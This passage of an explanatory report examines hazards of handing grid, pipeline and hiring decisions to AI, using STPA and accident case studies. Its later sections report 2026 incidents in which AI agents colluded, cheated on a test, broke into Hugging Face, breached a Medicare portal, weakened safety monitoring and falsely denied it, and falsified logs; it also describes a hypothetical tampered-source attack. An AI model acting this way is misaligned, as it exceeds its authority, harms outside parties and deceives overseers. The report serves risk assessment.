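A shorter analysis can examine one command from each system. Thomas's (2024) teaching slides on STPA show a control hierarchy with a human operator at the top, automated controllers below and a machine such as a pump at the bottom. For the pump, the command here is "stop", and the main hazards are pressure above the pipe's limit and oil leaking from a damaged section. For the screening tool, the command is "reject", and the main hazard is that it rejects qualified people without anyone having considered them.

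| Unsafe action | Pump controller: "stop" | Screening tool: "reject" |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A valve ahead has closed and the pump keeps running | A nurse without the licence the job requires goes through |
| Given wrongly | The line is sound, and the pump stops and cuts off a customer's fuel | A qualified applicant fails because the software misread a date |
| Mistimed | The pump stops only after the valve has begun to close | The rejection goes out before the applicant's test results arrive |
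| Stopped too soon or held too long | The pump restarts before anyone has checked the line for a leak | An old score keeps rejecting someone who has since qualified |

Reversing the entries gives the constraints. For instance, the pump must slow before the valve closes, and must not restart until someone has ruled out a leak. The tool must not reject anyone based on incomplete information or a score older than a limit the employer must set. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software built on machine learning, allows a softer constraint, under which the software either avoids faulty output or warns the user about it. A warning may be enough for a recruiter with ten applications, but it would do little for one with 2,000.

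### Causes inside a single system

**A poor target.** Designers train a controller to maximise a score, which may be a poor measure of what they want. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, normally to maximise its average reward. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) warns that this gives no hard guarantee against catastrophic actions. Suppose a controller saves $1,000 an hour but causes a $5 million blackout once in 10,000 hours. It gains $500 an hour on average, so training would favour it over a safe controller that saved $400. In hiring, the pymetrics models measured applicants' resemblance to current employees, which is not the same as being good at the job. The sign of a poor target is that the score keeps improving while a separate measure of the real aim, such as spare capacity on the lines or the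 performance of new recruits, does not.

**Conditions missing from the training data.** The worst days on a grid are rare, so a model has few of them to learn from. According to *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), an AI system faced with something new may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Two warning signs are an input outside the range of the training data and a small change in the input that produces a large change in the action.

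In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA to look for this second sign. A neural network has no separate parts to analyse, so they divide its task into phases and disturb each one. For a delivery drone, the phases were take-off and navigation, avoiding obstacles, and landing. The proposed disturbances include sensor noise, delayed readings and winds of up to 40 miles an hour, to find the limits within which the drone flies safely. A grid controller's phases might be normal running, the loss of a line, and restoration after a blackout. The method offers no formal guarantee, and a grid has many more combinations of conditions to try than a drone in a forest.

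**Drift.** A model can also lose accuracy because the world changes after training. CISA gives altered production processes as one cause. New data centres could similarly make a demand forecast less accurate. The sign of drift is an error that grows over months, particularly if it is always in the same direction. Drift is harder to see in hiring because rejected applicants leave no performance record, but a changing mix of applicants is at least a reason to check.

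**Bad sensor or applicant data.** An accurate sensor can still mislead. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose wheels lock during braking. The sensors correctly report a wheel speed of zero, so the brake controller treats the aircraft as stopped. On a pipeline, signs of bad data include a reading that never changes and flow readings that are inconsistent with each other. In hiring, a sudden rise in blank fields probably means that the software is no longer reading some CVs properly. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or their own senses.

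**Invented facts.** A language model produces plausible text without comparing it with the plant's records, unless someone adds that check. It might cite a valve that does not exist, or credit an applicant with a certificate that is not on their CV. A detail that nobody can trace to a source is a sign of this failure. CISA concluded in December 2025 that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology. Models have improved since, but the advice still holds for any system whose operators cannot check its statements in the time available.

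**Hostile input.** Someone may deliberately corrupt what the AI reads. In a hypothetical scenario from *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a grid operator's AI assistant relies on a tampered source and recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. The operator, tired and short of time, accepts it, and other tools then reuse the false information. A warning sign is a recommendation based on a document or reading that has changed without explanation or disagrees with an independent copy. The constraints in the tables apply whether a reading is wrong by accident or by design, though an attacker can choose the worst moment.

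### Causes that involve several systems

AI systems that each work well alone can do harm when they operate together. Suppose a grid is short of 100 MW and ten data centres receive the same signal. If the software at each one cuts its demand by 100 MW, the grid suddenly has a 900 MW surplus. All ten may then raise their demand again at once. The sign of this failure is that systems move together after the same signal or keep reversing one another's actions.

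Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues simulated a more general version in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND. In their model of a grid, some operators chose how much power to generate and others chose how much to take for their customers. Each pursued its own benefit, but all faced a heavy penalty if supply and demand did not match. Operators with AI could choose any possible action, while those without it could make only small changes to what they were already doing. The simulation ran 50 times for each level of AI adoption, with 1,000 rounds per run.

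With a few AI users, the grid settled close to the best possible result. With many, it got there faster, but more of the runs then fell into a much worse state and stayed there. All operators occasionally made a bad choice at random. Those without AI could make only small mistakes, which others could correct, but those with AI could make mistakes too large for others to offset. When Tapia and colleagues limited AI users to small changes too, the collapses stopped, but the grid settled at a worse result than it had with a few unrestricted users.

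This is weak evidence about real grids. The working paper tests one algorithm and only partly reproduces the results of the earlier study it builds on. "AI" in this part of the model means little more than a wider choice of actions, with the same tendency to pick a bad one occasionally. Better AI might make fewer bad choices. Giving the AI users more frequent turns, more reliable communications or better judgement did not cause similar collapses. The result is therefore mainly a reason to limit how far any one system, or any person with the same freedom, can move at a time.

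Systems that share a model can also fail together, even if they don't affect one another. Suppose two controllers each make a particular error on one day in 100. If the errors are independent, both will occur on the same day about once in 10,000 days. If both controllers run the same model on similar data, that could rise to once in 100 days. The N-1 criterion covers the loss of a single component, but a faulty update to a shared model could affect several power stations in the same minute. Thapa and colleagues point out that maps of physical connections don't show such links. The warning sign is that systems meant to back each other up have the same supplier, model and version, which ideally someone notices in the inventory before anything goes wrong. In hiring, an applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects may be rejected by the next because of the same error if both use the same model.

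### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that some systems will produce accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, which means that one step follows another with too little slack for anyone to intervene. Small faults in such a system will eventually combine into an accident that no single component explains. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

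The main criticism of Perrow's theory came from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian electricity company. These organisations ran complex, tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let whoever noticed a problem act on it. Perrow's defenders can reply that these organisations did not eliminate accidents, but that reply makes the theory hard to test, because there is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling and no date by which an accident should have happened.

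Leveson and Thomas accept that accidents can happen without any component failing, but they think engineers can prevent many of them by finding the dangerous interactions early. For someone delegating control, the most useful part of Perrow's work is his account of coupling. CISA warns that AI can couple actions more tightly and so raise the risk of cascading failure. A dispatcher who copies a forecast from one program into another is slow, but has a chance to notice that the number is absurd, and connecting the programs directly removes that chance. The good records in the Berkeley findings depended on experienced staff, and delegation may leave an organisation with fewer of them, so the findings are less reassuring here than they look. Hiring is more loosely coupled, and an employer can usually pause it for a day with little disruption.

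### What a hazard analysis cannot tell you

STPA lists ways in which harm could happen and gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that nobody can know how likely a failure is in a system that depends heavily on software. They cite an airliner battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Carlucci and colleagues add that nobody can yet calculate the probability of a catastrophic loss of control, because there is no agreed way to break the path to it into steps, no past case to count, and no mature test of a model's tendency to misbehave.

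The list may also be incomplete. Leveson and Thomas say their four kinds of unsafe action are provably complete, but an analyst still has to think of the circumstances that make an action unsafe, and Barrett and colleagues know of no method that guarantees finding every hazard. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that two competent teams would probably draw different diagrams and find different hazards. It is worth having someone who runs the equipment and someone who did not build the AI each look for omissions.

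The evidence that STPA works better than older methods comes partly from its inventors. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found every scenario the older methods did, and more, at much lower cost. Rosewater and Williams (2015), in *Analyzing system safety in lithium-ion grid energy storage*, thought it might be more cost-effective than probabilistic assessment for grid batteries. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, however, calls STPA labour-intensive and dependent on experts. STPA has also been adapted for systems that learn, but Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, found it unclear how effective or widely applicable the adapted versions were.

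Without probabilities, an organisation can still rank the entries by how bad the loss would be, but it cannot tell from the list whether the AI would be safer than the present arrangement. Even if the list contains many ways for an AI to disconnect the wrong customers, a tired dispatcher with a telephone could make most of the same mistakes. A fair comparison requires the same analysis of the people and devices that do the work now, together with any records of how often they get it wrong.

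## Learning from accidents in automated grids and pipelines

A hazard analysis includes only the hazards people thought of, so an organisation should also check it against past accidents. Official investigators have reconstructed four useful ones in detail: the North American blackout of 2003, the blackout in Spain and Portugal in 2025, a sudden fall in demand in Virginia in 2024, and an oil spill in Michigan in 2010. People and fixed-rule devices were running the equipment in all four, so these accidents are evidence about AI only by analogy. The analogy is stronger for some lessons than for others.

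### The alarm system that failed in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled while processing an alarm. New readings queued up until they overflowed their allotted memory, and the operators received no more alarms. The rest of the control-room software kept collecting valid readings, so operators could still check the state of the grid on their screens. But the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that for more than an hour, nobody in the control room realised that the system was not working properly.

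| Time | Lines and computers | Control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls | Nobody notices |
| 14:27 | A high-voltage line disconnects and reconnects itself | No alarm sounds, and an operator dismisses a neighbouring utility's call about it |
| 14:41 | The main server fails and hands its programs, including the stalled one, to a backup | The computers page an IT engineer but not the operators |
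| 14:54 | The backup fails too | Screens may take up to 59 seconds to refresh, instead of one to three |
| 15:05 | A second line touches a tree and disconnects, carrying only 44% of its rated load | No alarm sounds |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, and its diagnostics show every program running | The IT staff do not ask the operators whether the alarms work |
| 15:32 | A third line touches a tree and disconnects | No alarm sounds |
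| 15:41 | The line from 14:27 disconnects for good | A minute later, an operator tells the IT staff that the alarms are not working |

Power from these lines shifted to smaller ones, which failed in turn. Another high-voltage line disconnected just before 16:06, and the blackout spread across the region within minutes. It interrupted 61,800 MW of demand and cost the United States an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion.

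Investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. In a hazard analysis, this counts as a controller failing to give a needed command. The operators had the authority to disconnect the area, but they believed that the failed transmission lines were still in service.

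The alarm system lacked an independent check that it was working. A simple check would send a test alarm every minute and sound a buzzer on a separate circuit if the test did not arrive. That would have warned the operators about 50 minutes before the 15:05 failure. It would also have caught the mistake at 15:08, when the diagnostics checked that the programs were running but not that an alarm could reach anyone. The backup server did not help because it took over the same stalled program.

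By the time the operators and IT staff discussed a full restart, the grid was in such poor condition that they decided against it. They did not know how long a restart would take, and it would have left them with even fewer working tools. An organisation that plans to switch off a faulty AI system could face the same problem, because it may discover the fault only when it needs the system most.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) does not count "the alarm processor failed" as a cause, and holds responsible the people and organisations whose decisions allowed it. No warning told the operators that the alarms had stopped, but they had clues, including failed remote terminals and calls from other grid organisations about lines in trouble, and the company's alarm program had failed before. An investigation that stopped at "the AI made a mistake" would likewise miss the decisions that allowed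 the mistake.

### How Spain and Portugal lost power in half a minute

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was a failure of voltage control. Frequency is much the same across a whole grid, but voltage varies from place to place and depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines supply reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry less power.

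Voltage in Spain began to vary noticeably at about 10:30 that morning, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), by a 49-member panel led by experts from two grid operators unaffected by the blackout. Power flows later began to oscillate. The French and Spanish operators used an agreed procedure to damp the oscillations, but it also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage.

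Spain has shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, for this situation. Operators had disconnected some of them while the oscillations were pulling voltage down, and had to reconnect them by hand. At 12:32, only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected.

At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later, plants producing 727 MW disconnected around Badajoz, and others producing 928 MW followed within about a second in several provinces. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect. By 12:33:19, the grids of Spain and Portugal were losing synchronization with the rest of Europe. The last link to France, a direct-current cable that was still delivering its set amount of power, failed at 12:33:24, according to Power Magazine.

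The three groups of plants had supplied about 2,000 MW. That is 8% of the 25,638 MW of demand that Spain lost, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Portugal lost another 5,900 MW. Restoring the grid took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

Disconnecting at high voltage protects a plant's own equipment, but ENTSO-E found that many of the protection settings broke the applicable requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid. Some of the rules were also poor. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, close to the voltage at which plants disconnect, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Some conventional plants absorbed less than the rules required and faced no penalty. pv magazine reported that operators could not see this shortfall in real time.

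The automatic defences worked as designed but were meant for a different emergency. They disconnected customers, which helps when frequency is falling because generation is short. But disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage further on a grid where it is already too high.

Better automation might have helped here. Enlit, an energy trade publication, reported that the panel found substantial reactor capacity available but unused while the voltage rose. A reactor needs only a fixed rule to connect itself above a set voltage, and it could have acted in the 19 seconds between the first and second losses, when a person could hardly have diagnosed the problem. This alone might not have prevented the blackout, because the panel found no single cause and because many reactors switching at once could make the voltage drop too low.

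The blackout also shows that a hazard analysis based only on past accidents can miss new kinds of failure. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the investigation, describes it as the first of its kind in Europe, so a list drawn only from earlier European blackouts would have left it out. Afterwards, many people blamed more familiar causes, such as too much renewable energy or too little inertia, but UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) points out that neither was the cause.

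### Data centres that left the grid together

At about 19:00 on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia and caused a short circuit. Relays disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it, since many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another short circuit. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* counts six short circuits in 82 seconds. The relays cleared each one properly within 66 milliseconds, but each time nearby voltage dropped to between 25% and 40% of normal.

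Data centres protect themselves against such voltage dips by switching to batteries, and they usually return to the grid when the voltage recovers. But some also count the dips, and typically, after three in one minute, they move to backup power and stay there until someone reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand then left the grid for hours. The total loss of demand was about 1,500 MW, from some 60 data centres according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*.

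Generation now exceeded the remaining demand, so frequency rose slightly, to 60.047 Hz. Voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting equipment that supplies reactive power. The grid had no serious trouble, but its operators had not expected such an event. Planners had always prepared for losing a large generator, but not for losing so many customers at once.

The relays and the data centres' controls both followed their settings, which were individually sensible, but nobody seems to have compared them. The attempts to reconnect the line came in pairs, one from each end, so if the pairs had been more than a minute apart, controls with the typical setting would never have counted to three. NERC therefore advised grid companies to consider sensitive customers when they set the timing of reconnection attempts, and to require computer models of how large customers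 respond to faults.

A similar loss occurred in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. In the 2026 event, a single fault was enough to make data centres drawing 2,970 MW switch to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM, which runs the regional grid, put the overall loss at about 3,800 MW and restored the balance between generation and demand within nine minutes. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), PJM's presentation on the incident, attributes the loss to how the data centres' equipment probably responds to voltage disturbances. As in the Iberian cascade, but on a smaller scale, disconnections raised the voltage and so caused more disconnections, though in Virginia this stopped after one round.

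Regulators have been slow to respond. Six days before the 2026 incident, the US energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to submit the first mandatory standards for data centres by the end of the year. PJM does not expect rules on staying connected through a disturbance until 2027, at least two and a half years after the first incident.

### The leak that controllers explained away

Enbridge, a Canadian pipeline company, ran its Line 6B in Michigan from a control room in Edmonton, Alberta. The line burst near Marshall at 17:58 on 25 July 2010, as an operator was finishing a planned shutdown. Three alarms appeared on the operator's screen almost at once. Within five minutes the leak-detection software raised its most serious alarm, which meant a large volume of oil was unaccounted for.

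An analyst who specialised in that software blamed column separation, in which a pocket of vapour forms in the pipe and produces readings like those of a leak. The alarm then cleared, as such alarms did whenever the oil stopped flowing, and the operators stopped worrying. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) describes how this first explanation persisted for more than 17 hours.

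Enbridge required no written record of shift handovers, and the night shift's lead later told investigators that nobody had mentioned the alarm at this one. The shift restarted the line at 04:04, and new leak alarms began eight minutes later. A second analyst also blamed column separation. Company rules required a shutdown if the problem lasted more than 10 minutes, but a shift lead used a draft procedure that allowed longer, and the pumps ran for about an hour. Oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons. The operator told a colleague at the terminal that either the line had drained during the shutdown or it was leaking.

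The staff restarted the line anyway at 07:20 and pumped for another half hour. The two restarts sent about 683,000 gallons into the broken pipe, 81% of the oil spilled.

The reasoning had become circular. The second analyst called the alarms "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation, but the alarms were part of the evidence for whether column separation was occurring. Other evidence did not depend on that software. Pressure beyond the last working pump station stayed close to zero, most of the oil was not arriving, and the fairly flat land around Marshall makes column separation unlikely.

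Later that morning, a regional manager agreed to a third start, arguing that nobody had phoned to report a spill. Residents had been calling the emergency services about a smell since 21:25 the previous evening, but firefighters had searched for natural gas and found none, and nobody had contacted Enbridge. A gas company worker contacted Enbridge at 11:17, and the control room closed the valves a minute later. About 320 people reported symptoms of exposure to oil, and the clean-up had cost more than $767 million by 2012.

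Enbridge's 10-minute rule was the right safeguard, but controllers had become used to exceeding it. The company had adopted the rule after a 1991 spill in which its staff also mistook a rupture for column separation. The control system could have enforced the rule by stopping the pumps after 10 minutes and blocking a restart until someone had inspected the line. If it had, about 76,000 gallons would have entered the broken pipe instead of 683,000, assuming the average rate during the two restarts.

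Such a device would also stop sound pipelines. One analyst said that three out of five calls in a typical shift concerned column separation, so stoppages might have been frequent across Enbridge's whole network. On Line 6B, which had produced only three such alarms in the previous year, the device would have caused little disruption.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

AI systems can also fail silently, and their failures may be harder to detect. The Ohio alarm program stopped producing anything, so a test alarm would have exposed the failure. A trained model that has become poor at recognising leaks can still produce plausible readings and the occasional correct alarm. To check it, the operator would have to run it on recordings of real leaks from time to time, with the test disconnected from the shutdown controls, and see whether it still flags them.

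Any kind of controller can make local decisions that add up to a collapse. The Spanish plants and the Virginian data centres caused trouble because many of them responded to the same event in the same direction, whatever was inside each device. AI controllers that each protect their own site could do the same, and the problem could be harder to fix. After speaking to the owners, NERC could explain most of the Virginia incident with a single rule, triggered by three dips in a minute. An engineer can change that rule and predict the result. A trained model may have no such rule to change, so engineers would have to test many copies of it together against the disturbances they expect, and would be less sure that a correction had worked.

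The Enbridge case is the closest to current proposals for AI, because companies want models to do the analyst's job of sorting alarms and explaining them to busy operators. If Enbridge had trained such a model on its analysts' past diagnoses, the examples would have included many column separations and hardly any ruptures. A model that answered "column separation" every time would have scored very well in testing and been wrong on 25 July. The examples would also have included any mistakes the analysts had made.

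The Safety Board found that the staff deferred to the analyst, although he had no authority over them and his conclusion conflicted with their readings. People may defer to software in the same way, but that needs separate evidence, because the analyst was a colleague with 20 years' experience as an operator and the staff could question him.

The failure rates of relays and alarm programs are no guide to how often a trained model will fail. These accidents also give no evidence about whether an AI agent would exceed its authority, because none of the devices could form a plan or look for a way around a restriction. In Ohio and Michigan, people could have intervened throughout but did not understand that they needed to, so these accidents were failures rather than losses of control. The accident in Spain and Portugal came closer to a loss of control, because for about half a minute nobody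 could have stopped the cascade. Even then, the cause was the speed and number of the devices, and engineers could reset all of them afterwards.

The accidents also do little to support the argument that AI should take over because people perform badly. People did perform badly, and at Enbridge they had all night to notice that most of the oil was missing. An AI that compared the pumped and delivered volumes might well have stopped the line, but a few lines of ordinary code would have done the same. A fixed rule or a changed setting could have supplied the missing safeguard in all four cases. An organisation that wants AI to prevent accidents like these should first check whether it has installed the simpler safeguards.

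### What a clean record would be worth

The investigators did not attribute any of these four accidents to a trained model or an AI agent, so the cases cannot show how often such systems would cause an outage or a spill if they had direct control. A supplier's claim that no AI has ever caused one, even if true, would be weak evidence of safety while so few of these systems can operate equipment without a person's approval.

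A rough calculation shows how weak the evidence from a clean record can be. If a system has a chance p of causing an accident in any year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is roughly 3/n, which is the highest accident rate that is still reasonably plausible after n clean years. Suppose 20 AI controllers have each run a pipeline for a year without a spill. The chance of a spill could still be as high as 15% per controller per year, or about one every seven years. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years of combined operation without a spill. The calculation also assumes that the controllers fail independently, which copies of the same model may not do.

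Years in which the AI only gave advice should not count towards that total, because a dispatcher could have rejected bad advice before it did any harm. Years on an easy stretch of pipeline also count for little if the next controller will run a difficult one.

Investigators might also fail to recognise an AI-caused accident. If a model forecast too little demand and the grid ran short of reserves, the official report could describe the shortage without mentioning the model. To find the connection, investigators would need records of the model's inputs and recommendations, and even ordinary records can be hard to obtain. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the ENTSO-E panel had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish network and generating companies, and that some data was still missing when the panel published its first report.

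Near misses are more common than disasters and can be just as informative. The 2024 Virginia incident did no serious damage, but it revealed a weakness that caused a loss more than twice as large two years later. Anyone assessing an AI controller should ask its supplier how often operators have overridden it, how often a protection system has had to step in, and how many hours it has spent in direct control. A supplier that cannot answer has no safety record to offer, even if nothing has gone wrong.

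## Judging whether AI agents will stay within their authority

Unlike the devices in the Ohio, Iberian, Virginia and Michigan accidents, an AI agent can form a plan. An organisation that connects one to its equipment therefore has to judge whether the agent will keep to the actions its owners allowed. The organisation also has to judge whether it could take the work back after relying on the agent for years. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), uses the term active loss of control when an agent goes beyond what was allowed, and passive loss of control when people can no longer take the work back.

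Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A grid operator needs a definition that also covers brief losses, because half a minute without control was enough to black out Spain and Portugal.

### How deployment affects the risk

According to Bengio and colleagues, an AI system could escape human control only if it had the ability to undermine that control, a tendency to use that ability, and an environment that gave it the opportunity. Experts disagree about all three, and some think AI will never have the necessary abilities. A utility or an employer cannot resolve these disagreements, but it does choose the environment in which its AI system operates.

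Criticality is the importance of the systems the AI works with, such as an energy grid or a financial network. Access is what the AI can reach, including the internet, other software and people. Permissions are the actions it has authority to take, such as running code or moving money.

The list comes from *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), which concentrates on deployment because researchers have not agreed which abilities would be dangerous, or at what level. Stix and colleagues collected 40 scenarios of lost control from the literature and found only 12 concrete enough to compare. Two of the 12, a large power cut and a failure that spreads across several sectors, take place in critical infrastructure, and both come from the same earlier publication. Because the scenarios are invented, they are evidence of what researchers worry about, not of what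 is likely.

Stix and colleagues judge the stakes of a deployment by both the AI's setting and its task. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army works in a military setting, but the stakes are far lower than for one that helps choose targets. By the same reasoning, an AI that drafts replies to billing complaints does not have a critical job just because its owner runs a power grid. Stix and colleagues call a deployment high-stakes if a malfunction would probably do severe harm, and if complexity or lack of time would help the harm spread. Dispatching power stations meets both conditions. Rejecting job applicants can seriously harm each of them, but the employer usually has days to notice a malfunction.

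Access and permissions are easy to confuse. An AI may be able to open a social media site and read posts without having permission to publish, or it may have permission to publish but no connection to the site.

### Two deployments compared

The table scores two illustrative systems at the same utility. One forecasts demand from data it can read but not alter. The other is an agent that can send switching commands.

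| | Forecasting model with read-only data | Agent that can send switching commands |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Medium, or high if a dispatch program follows the forecast automatically | High, because a wrong command can black out a district or overload a line |
| Access | Low: weather, past consumption and one place to publish the forecast | High: live SCADA readings and a route to the breakers |
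| Permissions | Low: may publish a forecast | High: may open and close certain breakers |
| Worst result if it keeps to its permissions | A bad forecast leaves the grid short of reserves | It opens the wrong breakers during a storm |
| Worst result if it does not | Much the same, provided its account really is read-only | It operates any breaker its account can reach, or changes alarm settings |

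The most useful comparison is between an AI's access and its permissions, and adding up the scores would hide it. Permissions limit the harm an AI can do only if it keeps to them. Otherwise, the limit is its access. Suppose the agent has permission to operate 12 breakers, but its network account can reach 400. The utility is then relying on the agent's restraint to keep it from operating the other 388. The utility does not rely on the forecasting model's restraint at all, so a forecasting error is an ordinary failure, however much damage it does.

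Closing that gap mostly means limiting what the agent's account can technically do. How much the gap matters depends on whether agents actually exceed their permissions. Until 2026, most of the evidence on this came from laboratory experiments.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, who reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about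 700 agents joined the attack.

The agents were trying to pass the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Many agents had already cheated to get an answer, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they got it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how agents got their answers, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

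Some agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task but carried on. When one hesitated to run unauthorised code there, another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. A further alert on 19 July led it to the agents, eight days after they first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. FirstEnergy's operators and Enbridge's controllers also had warnings they did not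 understand, though nothing was trying to evade them.

OpenAI blamed four tendencies in its models: cheating for a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. It had also run the test with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to measure what the models could do.

The outside investigation has limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at one week of activity. To read some 1,300 very long transcripts, they had to rely on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential details, though the researchers say nothing important to their conclusions was lost except where they note it. They found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A utility that plans to reconstruct an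 accident from an agent's own log should therefore keep a second record that the agent cannot access.

Three other disclosures that year involved less activity. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for Medicare data, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident unacceptable.

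In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence, though the company said it had no satisfying explanation. The same misunderstanding could easily occur in a control room. A dispatcher who tells an agent to "clear the nuisance alarms" means the ones on the screen, but the agent might turn off whatever produces them.

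The same month, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

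None of these agents had been put in charge of a grid or a pipeline. The Hugging Face attackers were working with reduced safeguards on a test that required them to break into software, and many had tasks that nobody could complete. We therefore can't use the behavior of the 700 attackers to estimate how often a switching agent would exceed its permissions. But it does show that we can't assume an agent will stop at the limits of its task. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that agents could not yet sustain the long autonomous operation that loss of control would require. The July attack made part of that judgment out of date, because it went on for days, although it took hundreds of agents sharing their work.

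Researchers would disagree about how serious the incident was. Stix and colleagues class an agent making an unauthorised purchase or deleting a database as a "deviation", not loss of control, because the harm is small and easy to contain. They reserve "loss of control" for harm on a national scale, so the July attack would probably count as a deviation too. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, and level 4 covers measurable harm and evidence of strategic concealment. The attack began in a test and harmed an outside company, so it fits parts of both. A utility would probably learn more from the simpler question of whether the people affected could have stopped the agents. OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening, but Hugging Face could only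 defend itself.

### Whether the cause was poor configuration

One reply is that the agents were badly set up. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a LessWrong commentary, argues that reasonable monitoring, including the kind OpenAI already uses on its public services, would have caught them. The weak safeguards and unsolvable tasks support this view. If it is right, the 2026 record gives a utility that configures its agent carefully little reason to worry.

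OpenAI did not go that far. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, it concluded that alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions) had failed as much as security. It found that during one training run used to produce the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that the training then reinforced this behaviour. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone would prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Another LessWrong commentary, *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, objects to blaming unclear instructions, citing a model that understood its instructions and broke them anyway. But it accepts that in a separate incident, a test's public instructions conflicted with OpenAI's own.

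Deciding between these accounts would require investigating the training itself. METR wants outside investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR says a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

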